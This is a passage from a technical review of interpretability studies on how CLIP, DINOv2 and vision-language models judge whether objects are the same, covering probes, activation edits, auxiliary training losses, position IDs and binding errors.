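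Lepori and colleagues conclude that the comparison is "somewhat abstract". It works for blends that no training object contained, so the network cannot be relying on memorized objects. However, it fails for arbitrary vectors.

The results leave open a narrower kind of memorisation. Suppose the network had sixteen colour detectors, each of which responds when both objects contain its colour. If the colours are perpendicular vectors $c$ of length 1, the detectors' total response to two objects with colour vectors $x$ and $y$ could be

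$$\sum_c (c \cdot x)(c \cdot y) .$$

| Colour vector in both objects | Total response |
|---|---|
| Red | 1 |
| Red + blue | 2 |
| (Red + blue) / 2 | 0.5 |
| A vector perpendicular to all sixteen colours | 0 |

If the network answers "same" when the response is above about 0.5, it will do so for the sum, sometimes for the average, and not for the last vector. Two sums with no colour in common, such as red plus blue and green plus yellow, give a response of 0, so the network correctly answers "different". A network that had memorised sixteen colours would therefore produce roughly the ranking that Lepori and colleagues found.

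A general comparison based on distance could also favour sums over averages. If a coordinate has variance $\sigma^2$ across real objects, the difference between two independent real values has variance $2\sigma^2$, the difference between two averages has variance $\sigma^2$, and the difference between two sums has variance $4\sigma^2$. Averages therefore lie closer together than real colours, and a network with a fixed threshold might call two different averages "same".

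With averaged vectors, colour detectors would mostly fail when the answer should become "same", while a distance threshold would mostly fail when it should become "different". Scoring the two kinds of test separately would help to tell these explanations apart.

Accuracy on new objects is better evidence against a bank of detectors for particular shapes and colours. The CLIP network with 32-pixel patches still did well on discrimination when the shapes and colours were absent from fine-tuning. Detectors for only the training shapes and colours might still work if the new colours resembled blends of the old ones, but the new shapes would also have to resemble blends of the old shapes.

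### Whether random vectors are a fair test

One could reply that random vectors are very different from anything the network has processed before, so its failure shows only that nonsense inputs disrupt it. Similarly, a person's inability to compare two shades of ultraviolet doesn't show that they lack the concept of sameness.

Distance from normal activity cannot be the whole explanation, because sums of two real vectors worked better than averages, even though an average lies between the two vectors and a sum can lie well outside the range of real values. Direction may matter more. The average vectors for sixteen colours vary along at most fifteen directions. If the colour subspace had 100 dimensions, a random vector would have only about 15 per cent of its squared length along those fifteen, and most of the rest might have little effect on later layers. Random vectors may also be much longer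 or shorter than real ones.

The sampled vectors have a similar problem. Each coordinate has a realistic value, but drawing the coordinates separately can give combinations that no real colour produces.

Added and averaged vectors also keep separate content for each of an object's four patches, while sampled and random vectors put the same content in all four. This difference probably matters little, because Lepori and colleagues found broadly similar results in the CLIP network where each object fits inside one patch.

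A fairer test would use vectors from images of colours not used in fine-tuning. The network produces these vectors itself, so a general comparison should work on them. A broader test would mix the directions found in real colour vectors in new proportions, while keeping the usual length.

Unusual activations can also make a successful edit misleading. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built hidden pathways into language models. These pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, but edits could activate them. An edited vector's distance from its natural neighbours did not identify the edits that succeeded through these pathways. In one task, those edits were usually closer to natural activity than the other successful ones. A better check limited later neurons to the values they take when an unedited input leads to the same answer, then measured how much of the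 decision remained. It worked well unless every neuron in the hidden pathway stayed within its normal range.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits depended on neurons operating outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent for one type of edit on one task, after Liu and Chen barred the edit from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Hidden pathways may therefore be rare in ordinary use, but nobody has run this check on a vision transformer that judges sameness. The added vectors would be a good first case to test.

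### Reading and changing the verdict on a pair

RMTS allows a more direct test, because the network may need to record whether the two objects in each pair match before giving the final answer. Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to predict from a pair's tokens whether its objects match. In CLIP, the probe's accuracy peaked at about layer 5 and stayed at that level in the later layers.

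A linear probe for two outcomes has one vector of weights for "same" and one for "different". Each vector also defines a direction in the residual stream, so the researchers could use it to edit the tokens. To change a matching pair's verdict, they added the "different" direction to its tokens:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + d_{\text{different}} .$$

At layer 5 this reliably changed the network's final answer. In deeper layers, the success rate fell sharply.

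In the earlier example, the display pair is two green triangles and the sample pair is two purple circles, so the answer is "same". Adding the "different" direction to the network's representation of the circles leaves the image unchanged, but the later layers now treat the circles as a mismatched pair. The triangles still count as a matching pair, so the answer becomes "different".

If one of the green triangles had been a red hexagon, the display pair would already have been "different". The same edit to the purple circles would then make both pairs "different", so they would match and the answer would change from "different" to "same". The table gives all four cases.

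| Display pair | Sample pair | Answer | Direction added to sample pair | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same | Different | Different |
| Different | Same | Different | Different | Same |
| Same | Different | Different | Same | Same |
| Different | Different | Same | Same | Different |

The first two rows are the most informative. In them, adding the same direction to the same kind of pair has to produce opposite answers, depending on the other pair. A direction that only pushed the network towards answering "different" would work in the first row but fail in the second. Reliable success in both rows therefore suggests that the direction represents whether the objects in one pair are the same, and that later layers combine this with the same information about the other pair.

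As a control, Lepori and colleagues added the direction that already matched the pair, such as the "same" direction for two purple circles. This had little effect at any layer, so adding something to the tokens is not enough by itself to change the answer. A random direction of the same length would be a useful further control, because pushing a pair further towards its existing answer may disturb the network less than most edits.

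Adding a direction can also produce the expected result through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. This happened in the small network of Grant and colleagues, where the added direction worked only through a normally inactive unit. A hidden pathway in CLIP would have to be more complex, because its effect would need to reverse depending on whether the network judged the other pair to be the same or different.

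The experiment can't show whether the network compares the two verdicts or counts the mismatched pairs, because the edit would affect both methods in the same way. But the result is evidence against the possibility that the network never records a separate result for each pair, because the edit would then have had nothing to change.

### Why a verdict stays readable after it stops mattering

The probe can still read the verdict on a pair in layers where editing it no longer changes the answer. This can happen because layers add to the residual stream without erasing what is there. Suppose a head in layer 6 copies the verdict on the purple circles into the green triangles' tokens, where later layers use it. The original remains in the circles' tokens, so a probe at layer 9 can read it, but editing it there doesn't change the copy. The same may have happened to the count in Huang and Chang's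 network.

The size of the edit could also contribute. Vectors in the residual stream often grow as more layers add to them, so a direction added at its original length might be too small to have much effect in later layers. Applying the probe again after the edit would help separate the two explanations. If the probe now reads "different" but the network's answer doesn't change, the network has probably stopped using the verdict at that location. If the probe still reads "same", the edit was too weak.

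*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a task with the same logic as RMTS to set out three conditions for part of a system to represent a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the representation to be wrong. CLIP's judgments at layer 5 meet the first two conditions, but in deeper layers there is clear evidence only for the first.

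The edit makes the network treat two identical circles as different, which shows that a verdict can be wrong. Mistakes that the network makes without an edit would be more convincing evidence. CLIP gets 1.7 per cent of RMTS test images wrong, or about 109 of 6,400. If the probe at layer 5 misclassified exactly one pair in most of those images, the wrong verdict would help to explain the wrong answer.

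### Networks without a single direction for "different"

The edit also worked very well in DINOv2, and CLIP with 32-pixel patches gave broadly similar results to the 16-pixel version. It worked much less well in the DINO, supervised ImageNet and MAE networks. Halving or doubling the added directions in the DINO and ImageNet networks didn't help much. Lepori and colleagues conclude that these networks do not use one representation of "same" and one of "different" for all objects.

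That conclusion is plausible, but the edit could fail for other reasons. It changes only the objects' own tokens, so it would miss a verdict that the network stores in the background or the CLS token. It would also miss a verdict represented by a different direction for each colour or spread over several layers. MAE does fairly well on RMTS without passing this test, perhaps by comparing little more than colours.

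DINO, MAE and the supervised network gave largely similar results to CLIP in the invented-vector test. A network that can compare blended colours therefore does not necessarily use a single code for the result. The invented vectors test what the comparison can take as input, while the added directions test whether its output has the same form for all objects.

### How general the verdicts are

There is strong evidence that CLIP and DINOv2 have the second kind of generality, at least for the 256 objects used in training. Adding one direction changes the verdict on a pair, whatever its colours and shapes. Marcus's challenge is stricter because it requires the relation to extend to items that never appeared in training. The probe and the edit were tested on new images of objects that had appeared in training.

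CLIP's scores suggest that the verdicts might extend to new objects. With 32-pixel patches, it scored 90.5 per cent on RMTS with new shapes and colours, compared with 97.4 per cent on familiar ones. Applying the layer 5 edit to the new objects, without training the probe further, would show whether the network uses the same code for them as for familiar ones.

The probe may also detect something narrower than sameness. Few mismatched pairs share a colour, so a probe that detected only whether the colours matched would classify nearly every pair correctly. Researchers could train the probe on pairs that are identical or differ only in colour, then use its directions to make the edit on pairs that are identical or differ only in shape. If the edit still worked, the directions would represent a mismatch in general. If it failed, the network might represent colour matches and shape matches separately.

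Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a similar test for a child who can say whether two shapes match and whether two faces have the same expression. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, a general method for judging sameness should work on arrows too. If it doesn't, the child's internal state represents at best sameness within a limited domain. The equivalent test for CLIP would be to vary a property that was irrelevant during fine-tuning, such as size or orientation, retrain the model briefly, and check whether the same directions encode its judgment.

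The most demanding standard would require the network to apply one comparison both to objects and to relations. Geiger and colleagues built a network that does this by design. They first trained a small network to judge whether two vectors were equal. To judge whether two pairs showed the same relation, they then used its weights three times, once for each pair and once to compare the two results. The network beat chance on this two-pair task before seeing any examples, and was close to perfect within 2,000. A network with two hidden layers, trained on the task from scratch, needed more than 20,000.

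A vision transformer has different weights in every layer. If CLIP compares the objects around layer 5 and the results of those comparisons later, it cannot use the same weights for both steps. It could learn similar comparisons in both places, but no evidence so far shows that it does. CLIP and DINOv2 appear to have a general representation of whether two familiar objects match, and they use it to solve RMTS. It is still unclear whether either network has a concept of sameness that it could apply to anything it can represent, and the failure with random vectors is only weak evidence against this.

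## What makes the two stages appear

CLIP and DINOv2 show the two stages more cleanly than the other networks, keep shape and colour more separate, and score highest on RMTS. To find out whether these facts are connected, Lepori and colleagues compared networks with different pretraining and added training signals that push an untrained network towards the same organisation.

### Disentanglement and generalization

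For the comparison, Lepori and colleagues scored how well each network separates shape from colour. They averaged the best interchange intervention accuracy that DAS achieved for each property, so a network with 90 per cent success on colour swaps and 70 per cent on shape swaps would score 0.8.

Among networks fine-tuned on only 32 objects, those with higher disentanglement scores tended to be more accurate on both tasks. This was true for seen combinations of shape and colour, for unseen combinations, and for objects whose shape and colour were both new.

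This correlation is based on only six networks for discrimination and five for RMTS, where the researchers left out the network trained from scratch because it performed at chance. The three test sets add little independent evidence because they use the same networks. On familiar combinations in discrimination, the five pretrained networks score between 92.3 and 98.5 per cent, while the network trained from scratch scores 76.5 and could produce much of the trend by itself. CLIP and DINOv2 also had by far the most pretraining images, so any other property that improves with more images would correlate with accuracy too.

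The disentanglement score also depends partly on accuracy. A network that compared only colours would output "same" for two objects of the same colour, both before and after a swap that changed only shape. It would pass every shape test where the right answer is "same", fail every one where it is "different", and score about 50 per cent, even if its tokens separated colour and shape perfectly. It would also make mistakes on ordinary images.

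For networks trained on 32 objects, some of the source images contained combinations absent from training. The disentanglement score therefore already partly tests how a network handles new combinations, and Lepori and colleagues concede that the correlation is "not extremely surprising". A measure that did not depend on the network's answers would avoid both problems. For example, researchers could train a probe to read shape from objects in some colours and test it on objects in other colours.

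### How much the amount of data explains

Lepori and colleagues suggest that whether a network develops two stages depends more on the amount of pretraining data than on the training objective. The networks pretrained on more images do have clearer stages. CLIP and DINOv2, pretrained on 400 million and 142 million images, have clear stages. The supervised network, pretrained on 14.2 million, has less distinct ones, and DINO and MAE, pretrained on 1.28 million each, have none.

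Training data and objective vary together across the five networks, which makes their effects hard to separate. DINO and DINOv2 come closest to a fair comparison of the effect of data, because their objectives are related, though not identical, and DINOv2 had about 111 times as many images. But DINOv2 also uses smaller patches and was trained on larger images.

Accuracy tracks the amount of pretraining data less closely than attention does. On RMTS, MAE beats the supervised network after training on all 256 objects, despite being pretrained on an eleventh as many images, but the supervised network leads after training on 32 objects. On new combinations, the supervised, DINO and MAE networks score within about a point of one another despite the elevenfold difference in data. DINOv2, with ten times more data than the supervised network, scores about ten points higher. There could be a threshold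 between 14 and 142 million images, or something else about DINOv2 and CLIP could be responsible.

Studies that change the amount of data within one design are better evidence. In *ViT-P* (2022), researchers pretrained a vision transformer on smaller and smaller datasets and fine-tuned it on the same small photographs. As the pretraining data shrank, the model's accuracy declined and it began to lack local heads. This agrees with Raghu and colleagues' findings. In both studies, however, "local" means attending over short distances in the image, not within one object.

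*ConViT* (2021) tracked attention during the training of DeiT, a vision transformer designed to learn from ImageNet's 1.28 million images alone. In the first few epochs (passes through the data), attention became more local in every layer. Later it stayed local in the lower layers and gradually spread out again in the upper ones. So a dataset of this size can be enough for local attention to come before global attention in the order of layers, at least if local and global are defined by distance. Attention was also more local when DeiT learned to imitate a convolutional network, which suggests that the training signal matters as well as the number of images.

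In the twin-blob test by Tartaglini and Lepori, networks pretrained on more images don't tend to be better at binding patches into objects. Across the five kinds of pretraining, the rank correlation between the number of pretraining images and probe accuracy is about −0.1, using the 16-pixel versions of CLIP and the supervised network. MAE has the highest accuracy, and CLIP ranks fourth. Large datasets therefore probably don't contribute to the two stages by improving this ability.

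The training objective could contribute by making some features of an object more useful than others. Li and colleagues propose that captions such as "the red car" give CLIP a label for each object, which makes the representations of that object's patches more similar. Such captions also name colour and kind in separate words, which might lead CLIP to represent them separately. But DINOv2 separates shape from colour and was trained without captions, so captions can't be necessary for this separation.

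To separate these explanations, researchers could pretrain one architecture with one objective on nested subsets of a large dataset, say 1, 10 and 100 million images, and then repeat this with a second objective. They would then fine-tune every network on discrimination and measure attention within and between objects. They would also need to use the same number of training steps for every network, since training can repeat a small dataset many times.

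### Two added losses

In a more controlled experiment, Lepori and colleagues trained networks from random weights. They added terms to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and checked whether the networks then learned the tasks.

The disentanglement loss acts on the object tokens at layer 3. It splits each token's 768 numbers in half. One probe tries to name the object's shape from the first half, and another tries to name its colour from the second:

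$$L_{\text{disentangle}} = \text{error}\big(\text{shape} \mid h_{1:384}\big) + \text{error}\big(\text{colour} \mid h_{385:768}\big).$$

The probes are trained with the network, and their errors also adjust the network's weights. Training therefore rewards the network for making shape readable in one half of the token and colour in the other.

The pipeline loss acts on attention. On both tasks it encourages attention within objects in layers 3, 4 and 5, and attention between the two objects of a pair in layers 6 and 7. For RMTS it also encourages attention between pairs in layers 8 and 9. This roughly copies the order in CLIP. In each of these layers, the researchers picked four, six or eight heads at random before training and kept the same ones throughout. If $s_{lh}$ is the score of head $h$ in layer $l$ for the desired kind of attention, with a maximum of 1, the loss is

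$$L_{\text{pipeline}} = \frac{1}{|\Lambda|}\sum_{l\in\Lambda}\Big(1-\frac{1}{|H_l|}\sum_{h\in H_l}s_{lh}\Big),$$

where $\Lambda$ is the set of layers and $H_l$ the chosen heads in layer $l$. If the average scores in layers 3 to 7 were 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, the loss would be 0.3.

The pipeline loss doesn't fully determine how a head attends. For example, a head could get a perfect within-object score if every patch attended only to itself, which would move no information between patches.

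Both losses also give the network information that its same-different labels don't contain. The disentanglement loss supplies the name of every shape and colour, and the pipeline loss supplies the location of every object. CLIP received neither during fine-tuning.

### Effects on discrimination

The table shows discrimination accuracy, in percent, for networks with 16-pixel patches trained from scratch on 32 objects. For this task, the full pipeline loss has two terms, within-object and within-pair.

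| Added loss | Training images | Seen combinations | Unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 76.5 | 76.0 |
| Disentanglement | 97.3 | 94.6 | 86.1 |
| Within-object only | 91.6 | 88.8 | 84.5 |
| Within-pair only | 93.0 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Full pipeline | 95.6 | 93.9 | 92.3 |

Either loss alone raises accuracy on seen combinations of shape and colour to about 94 per cent. Surprisingly, accuracy on new combinations falls more with the disentanglement loss, which is meant to separate shape from colour, than with the pipeline loss (8.5 points against 1.6).

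The choice of training objects may explain this. Identifying one of 16 shapes takes four bits of information. If each colour appears on only two shapes, the shape probe can get three of those bits from colour, and nothing in the loss keeps colour out of the half meant for shape. On an unseen combination of colour and shape, that shortcut points to the wrong shape. A loss that also penalised the network whenever a probe could read colour from the shape half would be a stronger test of disentanglement.

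The disentanglement loss also helps when each object fits inside one token, so that the network has no parts to join. In a network with 32-pixel patches, the loss raised accuracy from 88.0 to 99.7 per cent on seen combinations and from 78.3 to 93.5 per cent on unseen ones. This gain must come from better information about each object rather than from joining its parts.

### Why RMTS needs both

On RMTS, one loss is not enough.

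| Added loss | Training images | Seen combinations | Unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| Disentanglement | 53.9 | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| Full pipeline | 66.1 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Both | 95.1 | 94.1 | 77.4 |

With the pipeline loss alone, the network does better than chance only on its training images, so it has partly memorised them.

Poor comparison of single pairs cannot account for these failures. If a network judges each pair correctly with probability $p$, independently, its RMTS answer is right when both verdicts are right or both are wrong:

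$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 .$$

With the disentanglement loss, a network reaches 94.6 per cent on discrimination. If it judged each RMTS pair that well and combined the results, it would score about 90 per cent on RMTS, but it scores 54.4. By the same calculation, a network trained without added losses, which reaches 76.5 per cent on discrimination, would score 64 per cent on RMTS.

The labels probably explain this. In RMTS, the answer is "same" for half of the images whose first pair matches and for half of those whose first pair does not. A network that judges one pair perfectly but cannot judge the other therefore still scores 50 per cent. Training on the final answer does not reward learning half of the solution, whereas discrimination training rewards every improvement in comparing two objects. The within-pair loss separately trains the network to bring the two objects of each pair together.

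Lepori and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of the disentanglement loss and the three parts of the pipeline loss. In five of these settings, the model scored clearly above chance on combinations seen in training.

| Losses included | Seen combinations | Unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 91.4 | 77.4 |
| All except within-object | 87.7 | 76.5 |
| All except between-pair | 83.2 | 68.8 |
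| Disentanglement and within-pair | 85.6 | 68.7 |
| Within-object and within-pair | 61.3 | 50.8 |

Removing either the disentanglement loss or the within-pair loss from the full set returns the network's accuracy to about 50 per cent. Removing the within-object loss lowers accuracy by only 3.7 points, probably because the disentanglement loss already has much of the same effect. A probe can decode the shape from one token only if that token contains information from the object's other patches.

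The small differences in this table may be noise. The paper reports 94.1 per cent for all four losses in one table and 91.4 in another, and 54.4 and 49.4 for disentanglement alone. Separate training runs could easily differ by this much. The between-pair loss has a more consistent effect on unseen combinations, adding about eight points with or without the within-object loss.

Even with all four losses, accuracy on unseen combinations is 77.4 per cent, far below CLIP's 98.3. By the formula above, this accuracy corresponds to judging each pair correctly about 87 per cent of the time, which is close to the 86.1 per cent achieved with the disentanglement loss on unseen combinations in the discrimination task. The network may therefore combine its judgements about the pairs well but still judge unfamiliar objects poorly.

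### Whether pretrained networks depend on this structure

A network without the two stages learns better when the added losses push it towards them, but this doesn't show that CLIP succeeds because of its stages. Good visual features could produce both CLIP's stages and its accuracy, with the stages contributing little. The losses also give the network extra information, which makes it hard to attribute the improvement to the structure alone. Training the network to identify each shape and colour might help even if it could store both anywhere in the token.

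Li, Tian and colleagues found some evidence, on ordinary image tasks, that attention patterns matter in their own right. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, they used only the attention patterns from a pretrained network to guide a new one, which learned its own features from scratch. The new network performed about as well on later tasks as a pretrained network.

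Researchers could use the same method here, training one new network on discrimination with CLIP's attention patterns and another with DINO's. If only the first did well on new objects, CLIP's attention patterns would explain much of its advantage. Conversely, they could fine-tune CLIP with a penalty on within-object attention in the early layers. If it learned RMTS as well as it does without the penalty, the early stage would be a product of pretraining that the task does not require.

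### What learning theory predicts

Theoretical work on sameness mostly concerns the later stage, because it starts with each object as a single vector or symbol. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan study an MLP that receives two vectors, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and must say whether they are identical. They first write down a solution with four hidden units, which simplifies to

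$$f = \big|\mathbf{1}\cdot(z_1+z_2)\big| - \rho\,\big|\mathbf{1}\cdot(z_1-z_2)\big| .$$

Here $\mathbf{1}\cdot z$ is the sum of a vector's numbers, and the answer is "same" if $f$ is positive. For identical vectors, the second term is zero. For $(3,1)$ and $(1,5)$ with $\rho = 10$, $f$ is $10 - 20 = -10$, so the answer is "different". If the vectors are random and different, the network answers "different" with probability $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arctan\rho$, which is 94 per cent for $\rho = 10$ and 99 per cent for $\rho = 100$.

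Whether training produces such a solution depends on how much the hidden units change. In "rich" learning they change a lot, and the MLP develops some units that add the two vectors and others that subtract them. These units help explain why the MLP needs so few training items. They don't form in "lazy" learning, where the hidden units stay close to their random starting values.

Rich learning also helped on images of five-square shapes that could appear rotated. But the network with the richest learning did worst at judging whether two photographs showed the same category, possibly because it overfitted the training images.

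Lepori and colleagues report a learning rate of one millionth for all their models, which is cautious for fine-tuning and very low for a network with random weights. Under this theory, the features of the networks trained from scratch may have changed too little for them to learn a general comparison. If so, the added losses might have helped partly by forcing the early layers to change. Training from scratch at several higher rates would show how much of the failure comes from missing structure and how much from slow learning.

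Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) prove in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* that standard MLPs never generalise to unseen symbols on tasks like this, however much training data they get, while a wide enough transformer does. This seems to conflict with Tong and Pehlevan's result about MLPs because the inputs differ. In the proof each symbol has its own input units, whereas Tong and Pehlevan spread every symbol over all the inputs, the condition that Geiger and colleagues also emphasise. Objects in a picture are closer to Tong and Pehlevan's inputs, since different shapes and colours activate many of the same units.

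Transformers have an advantage because attention compares tokens by multiplying them. The products show which tokens match, and they stay the same if one symbol replaces another throughout. Boix-Adserà and colleagues made this comparison easier to learn by adding one trainable number $a$ to each head, which changes the score between two tokens to

$$h_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K h_j + a\,h_i^\top h_j .$$

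This cut the training data needed for the symbol tasks by about a factor of ten. It might help less with same-different pictures, because the best-matching patches are blank.

Their theorem also predicts that more varied training items improve generalisation. One part of the error bound shrinks with $\sqrt{1/\rho}$, where $\rho$ now measures variety. For mismatched pairs of equally common objects, $\rho$ is 16 with 32 objects and 128 with 256, so that part of the bound should be about 2.8 times smaller with the larger set. With the larger set, the CLIP network with 32-pixel patches was about four points more accurate on new objects in RMTS, as predicted, but about two points less accurate in discrimination. The theorem assumes a one-layer transformer in which only the final weights are trained, so a pretrained network could easily behave differently.

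Neither theory explains how a network combines patches into whole objects. The networks trained from scratch give a rough idea of how much that step matters. On discrimination with 32 objects, the network that had each object in one token scored 88.0 per cent on seen combinations, and the one that had to join four tokens scored 76.5 per cent. On unseen combinations the gap was only about two points, so having each object in one token did little to help the network generalise.

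## Evidence from vision-language models

Lepori and colleagues found the two stages in networks that they had fine-tuned on simple coloured shapes. General-purpose vision-language models usually have had no such fine-tuning. In most of them, the language model receives the image tokens from a vision transformer (the encoder) before the text of the question, and each token can attend only to earlier ones. The image tokens therefore cannot take in information from the question, although the text tokens can take in information from the image.

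### Position IDs

*Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) studies how vision-language models track which features belong to which object. It tests seven open models: Qwen2-VL, three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, and LLaVA-OneVision. In the main task, the image contains several coloured shapes, the prompt describes all but one, and the model has to describe the remaining one. Each shape covers four patches, as in most of Lepori and colleagues' images.

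Suppose an orange triangle is on the left and a purple one on the right, and the prompt is "There is an orange triangle and a". According to Assouel and colleagues, the language model completes it in three steps:

1. At the words "orange triangle", ID retrieval heads find the matching patches and take from them a code for the object's position, which the paper calls a position ID.
2. At the final word, ID selection heads use this ID to work out the ID of the object that the prompt has not described.
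3. Feature retrieval heads use the second ID to find the purple triangle's patches and take its colour and shape from them.

A position ID works like a label that the model can attach to any object, whatever its colour or shape. To find where each step happens, the researchers compared the similarities between activations with those expected from a pure position code or a pure feature code. They also patched single attention heads, and in Qwen2-VL the two methods broadly agreed.

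| Step | Layers where the code is clearest | Layers with most of the heads |
|---|---|---|
| ID retrieval | 14–17, at the prompt's description | 12–16 |
| ID selection | 18–21, at the last token | 18–19 |
| Feature retrieval | 23–26, at the last token | 20–27 |

The patching test for the first two steps is well designed. The source image has the same two triangles in swapped positions, so the correct answer is still "purple". If a head carried the colour purple, copying its output would change nothing. If it carries a position, the copied ID now points to the wrong side of the original image, and the model should move towards repeating "orange". With $a$ as the original answer, $a^*$ as the predicted new one, and $M$ and $M^*$ as the model's scores before and after the patch, the effect is

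$$s = \big(M^*[a^*] - M^*[a]\big) - \big(M[a^*] - M[a]\big).$$

If "purple" leads "orange" by 4 before the patch and by 1 after it, $s$ is 3, even though the model still answers "purple". Single heads can therefore score well without changing any answers.

The test for feature retrieval heads is weaker because its source image has a different correct answer, so a head that only passed on an answer that had already been computed would also score highly.

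### Editing the IDs

Stronger evidence comes from edits to several heads at once. Assouel and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs for each position to estimate its ID, then subtracted the original ID $d_o$ and added the target ID $d_t$:

$$\tilde o_h = o_h + \alpha\,(d_t - d_o).$$

The edits were tested on realistic rendered scenes with two coloured animals. For feature retrieval heads, the queries were edited instead of the outputs. The edits made the models name the other animal's colour more than 79 per cent of the time, for all three types of head in all seven models. These figures are for the best edit strength $\alpha$ and number of heads from a range of settings, so they may be somewhat inflated.

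Another edit swapped the position IDs in the keys of two objects' patches. A model asked for the colour of one shape should then give the colour of the other. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, an earlier version of the paper, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) reported success rates of 93 to 99 per cent in Qwen2-VL when they edited layers 21 to 28. Editing only earlier layers worked far less well. This result supports the third step better than the patching test does, because the edit changes where the heads attend without supplying a new colour.

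In the Qwen models, the IDs mainly encode an object's position relative to the other objects. The researchers placed a two-by-two group of shapes in each corner of a three-by-three grid in turn, so that the shape in the centre of the grid was in a different corner of the group each time. That shape's ID changed with its position in the group. The evidence for relative position was less clear in the LLaVA models.

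IDs estimated from the description task also worked for questions such as which colour is directly to the left of a given object. Adding the correct object's ID raised accuracy in five models, while the other two were already close to perfect. The gain shows that the models use the same IDs in both tasks. It doesn't show that they became better at working out spatial relations, because the edit gives them the location of the answer.

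### Position codes on words

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, found a similar code in the words that name objects. They placed rendered objects in each cell of a four-by-four grid and recorded the activation $\phi$ of the object's name in a question. For each object they subtracted its average $\bar\phi$ over all positions, then averaged the result over $N$ objects:

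$$\Delta(i,j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[\phi(o_n; i,j) - \bar\phi(o_n)\big].$$

The subtraction removes most of what is specific to a dog or a chair and leaves a code for the cell. In photographs, adding the code for one side and subtracting the code for the other reversed a median of about 64 per cent of left-right judgements across 11 models. Random vectors of the same length reversed 29.5 per cent, so disturbing the word's activation probably accounts for part of the effect.

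A code attached to a word can separate a cup from a plate, but not two identical cups, because they share the word "cup". The IDs in the image patches are more useful for judging sameness because each cup has its own patches. These IDs might come from the encoder, since some heads of DINOv2 use position to separate identical zebras, but neither study traced them back to the encoder.

### Binding errors

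Vision-language models often attach a feature to the wrong object when objects share features. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whether an image contained a target. The models always detected a green circle among red ones, even with 50 distractors. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90 per cent with five objects and fell sharply with more.

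Assouel and colleagues link such errors to the first two steps. They compared images of four objects that shared two colours and two shapes with images in which every object had its own colour and shape. When objects shared features, the position IDs were less accurate at the prompt's descriptions and less distinct at the last token, and the models made more mistakes. This is probably because "red square" also partly matches a red circle and a blue square, so the heads retrieve the wrong position or a mixture of several. In the earlier version, they also reported that editing the heads' outputs could rescue performance.

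*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) reports matching evidence in Qwen2.5-VL, whose attention during search went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target. Training models to write down each object's coordinates in turn eliminated binding errors in counting and search. In Molmo-7B, a model already trained this way, attention moved from object to object as the model wrote. Replacing the attention maps for one object with those for another made the model more likely to write the second object's coordinates, and the effect was strongest in layer 19.

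Matching pairs should be the hardest case for judging sameness. "The red star" describes both of two identical red stars equally well, so an attention head that searches by colour and shape cannot distinguish them. A model could avoid the problem by searching by position instead, for "the left object" and "the right object". The images that Assouel and colleagues used to study errors never repeated an object, so they do not show how models handle matching pairs.

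### Where comparisons between images fail

A comparison can fail because the encoder loses a detail, the detail does not reach the right tokens, or the language model compares the objects badly or doesn't use the result. Zhang's four-option test of matching across two images separates some of these causes. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B; guessing would score 25 per cent. The attention ratio compares how strongly the correct option and the wrong options attend to the marked item in the first image, averaged over the heads that compare the images.

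| | Exact copy of a squiggle | Same physical point | Same part of a different object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 41% | 77% | 44% |
| Probe where the model gives its answer | 64% | 80% | 43% |
| Readout from the marked image regions | 100% | 86% | 60% |
| Attention ratio | 10.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The model compares exact copies successfully, and the result reaches the answer position, but the model often gives a different answer. For parts of different objects, such as the same joint on two bicycles, the image tokens contain useful information, but the language model compares them only weakly.

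The first conclusion is less secure than the second. Removing or amplifying the information that the probe used changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so the model apparently doesn't use that information at that layer. But even a much larger edit towards a different answer at the same layer changed only about 3 to 4 per cent of the answers on squiggles, so the smaller edits might have had little effect because the layer is hard to influence.

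Further training provides good evidence that the encoder isn't the main obstacle to matching parts. Zhang left the encoder unchanged and trained small additions to the language model's attention layers, which raised accuracy on new pairs from 43 to 79 per cent. The encoder must already have supplied enough information for that score. Training only the queries and keys of the 32 comparison heads gave 71 per cent, but training 32 random heads from the same layers gave 68, so most of the gain did not depend on choosing those particular heads.

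*STATUS Bench* (2025) also suggests that the encoder preserves details. It tested Qwen2.5-VL on pairs of images with subtle differences in an object's state. The encoder's outputs for the two images were almost as far apart when the model failed as when it succeeded. A common error was giving both images the same label. When the researchers required different labels, and used the image the model favoured for each label to decide which went where, accuracy rose to 73.8 per cent. Random assignment would give 50.

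The evidence that the encoder causes errors comes mostly from an older model, LLaVA-1.5. When LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 gave wrong left-right answers, Kang and colleagues found that the position codes on the words tended to be wrong too, so the later reasoning was consistent with the wrong information it received. When they blurred parts of the image, LLaVA's wrong answers depended more on regions away from the object, which they attribute to poor detection by the encoder. Llama showed no such difference, so they attribute its errors to the transfer of information from image to words. They call these conclusions preliminary. LLaVA's result could also come from a transfer failure, since a word that attends to the wrong patches would make the answer depend on the wrong region.

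### Comparing names instead of shapes

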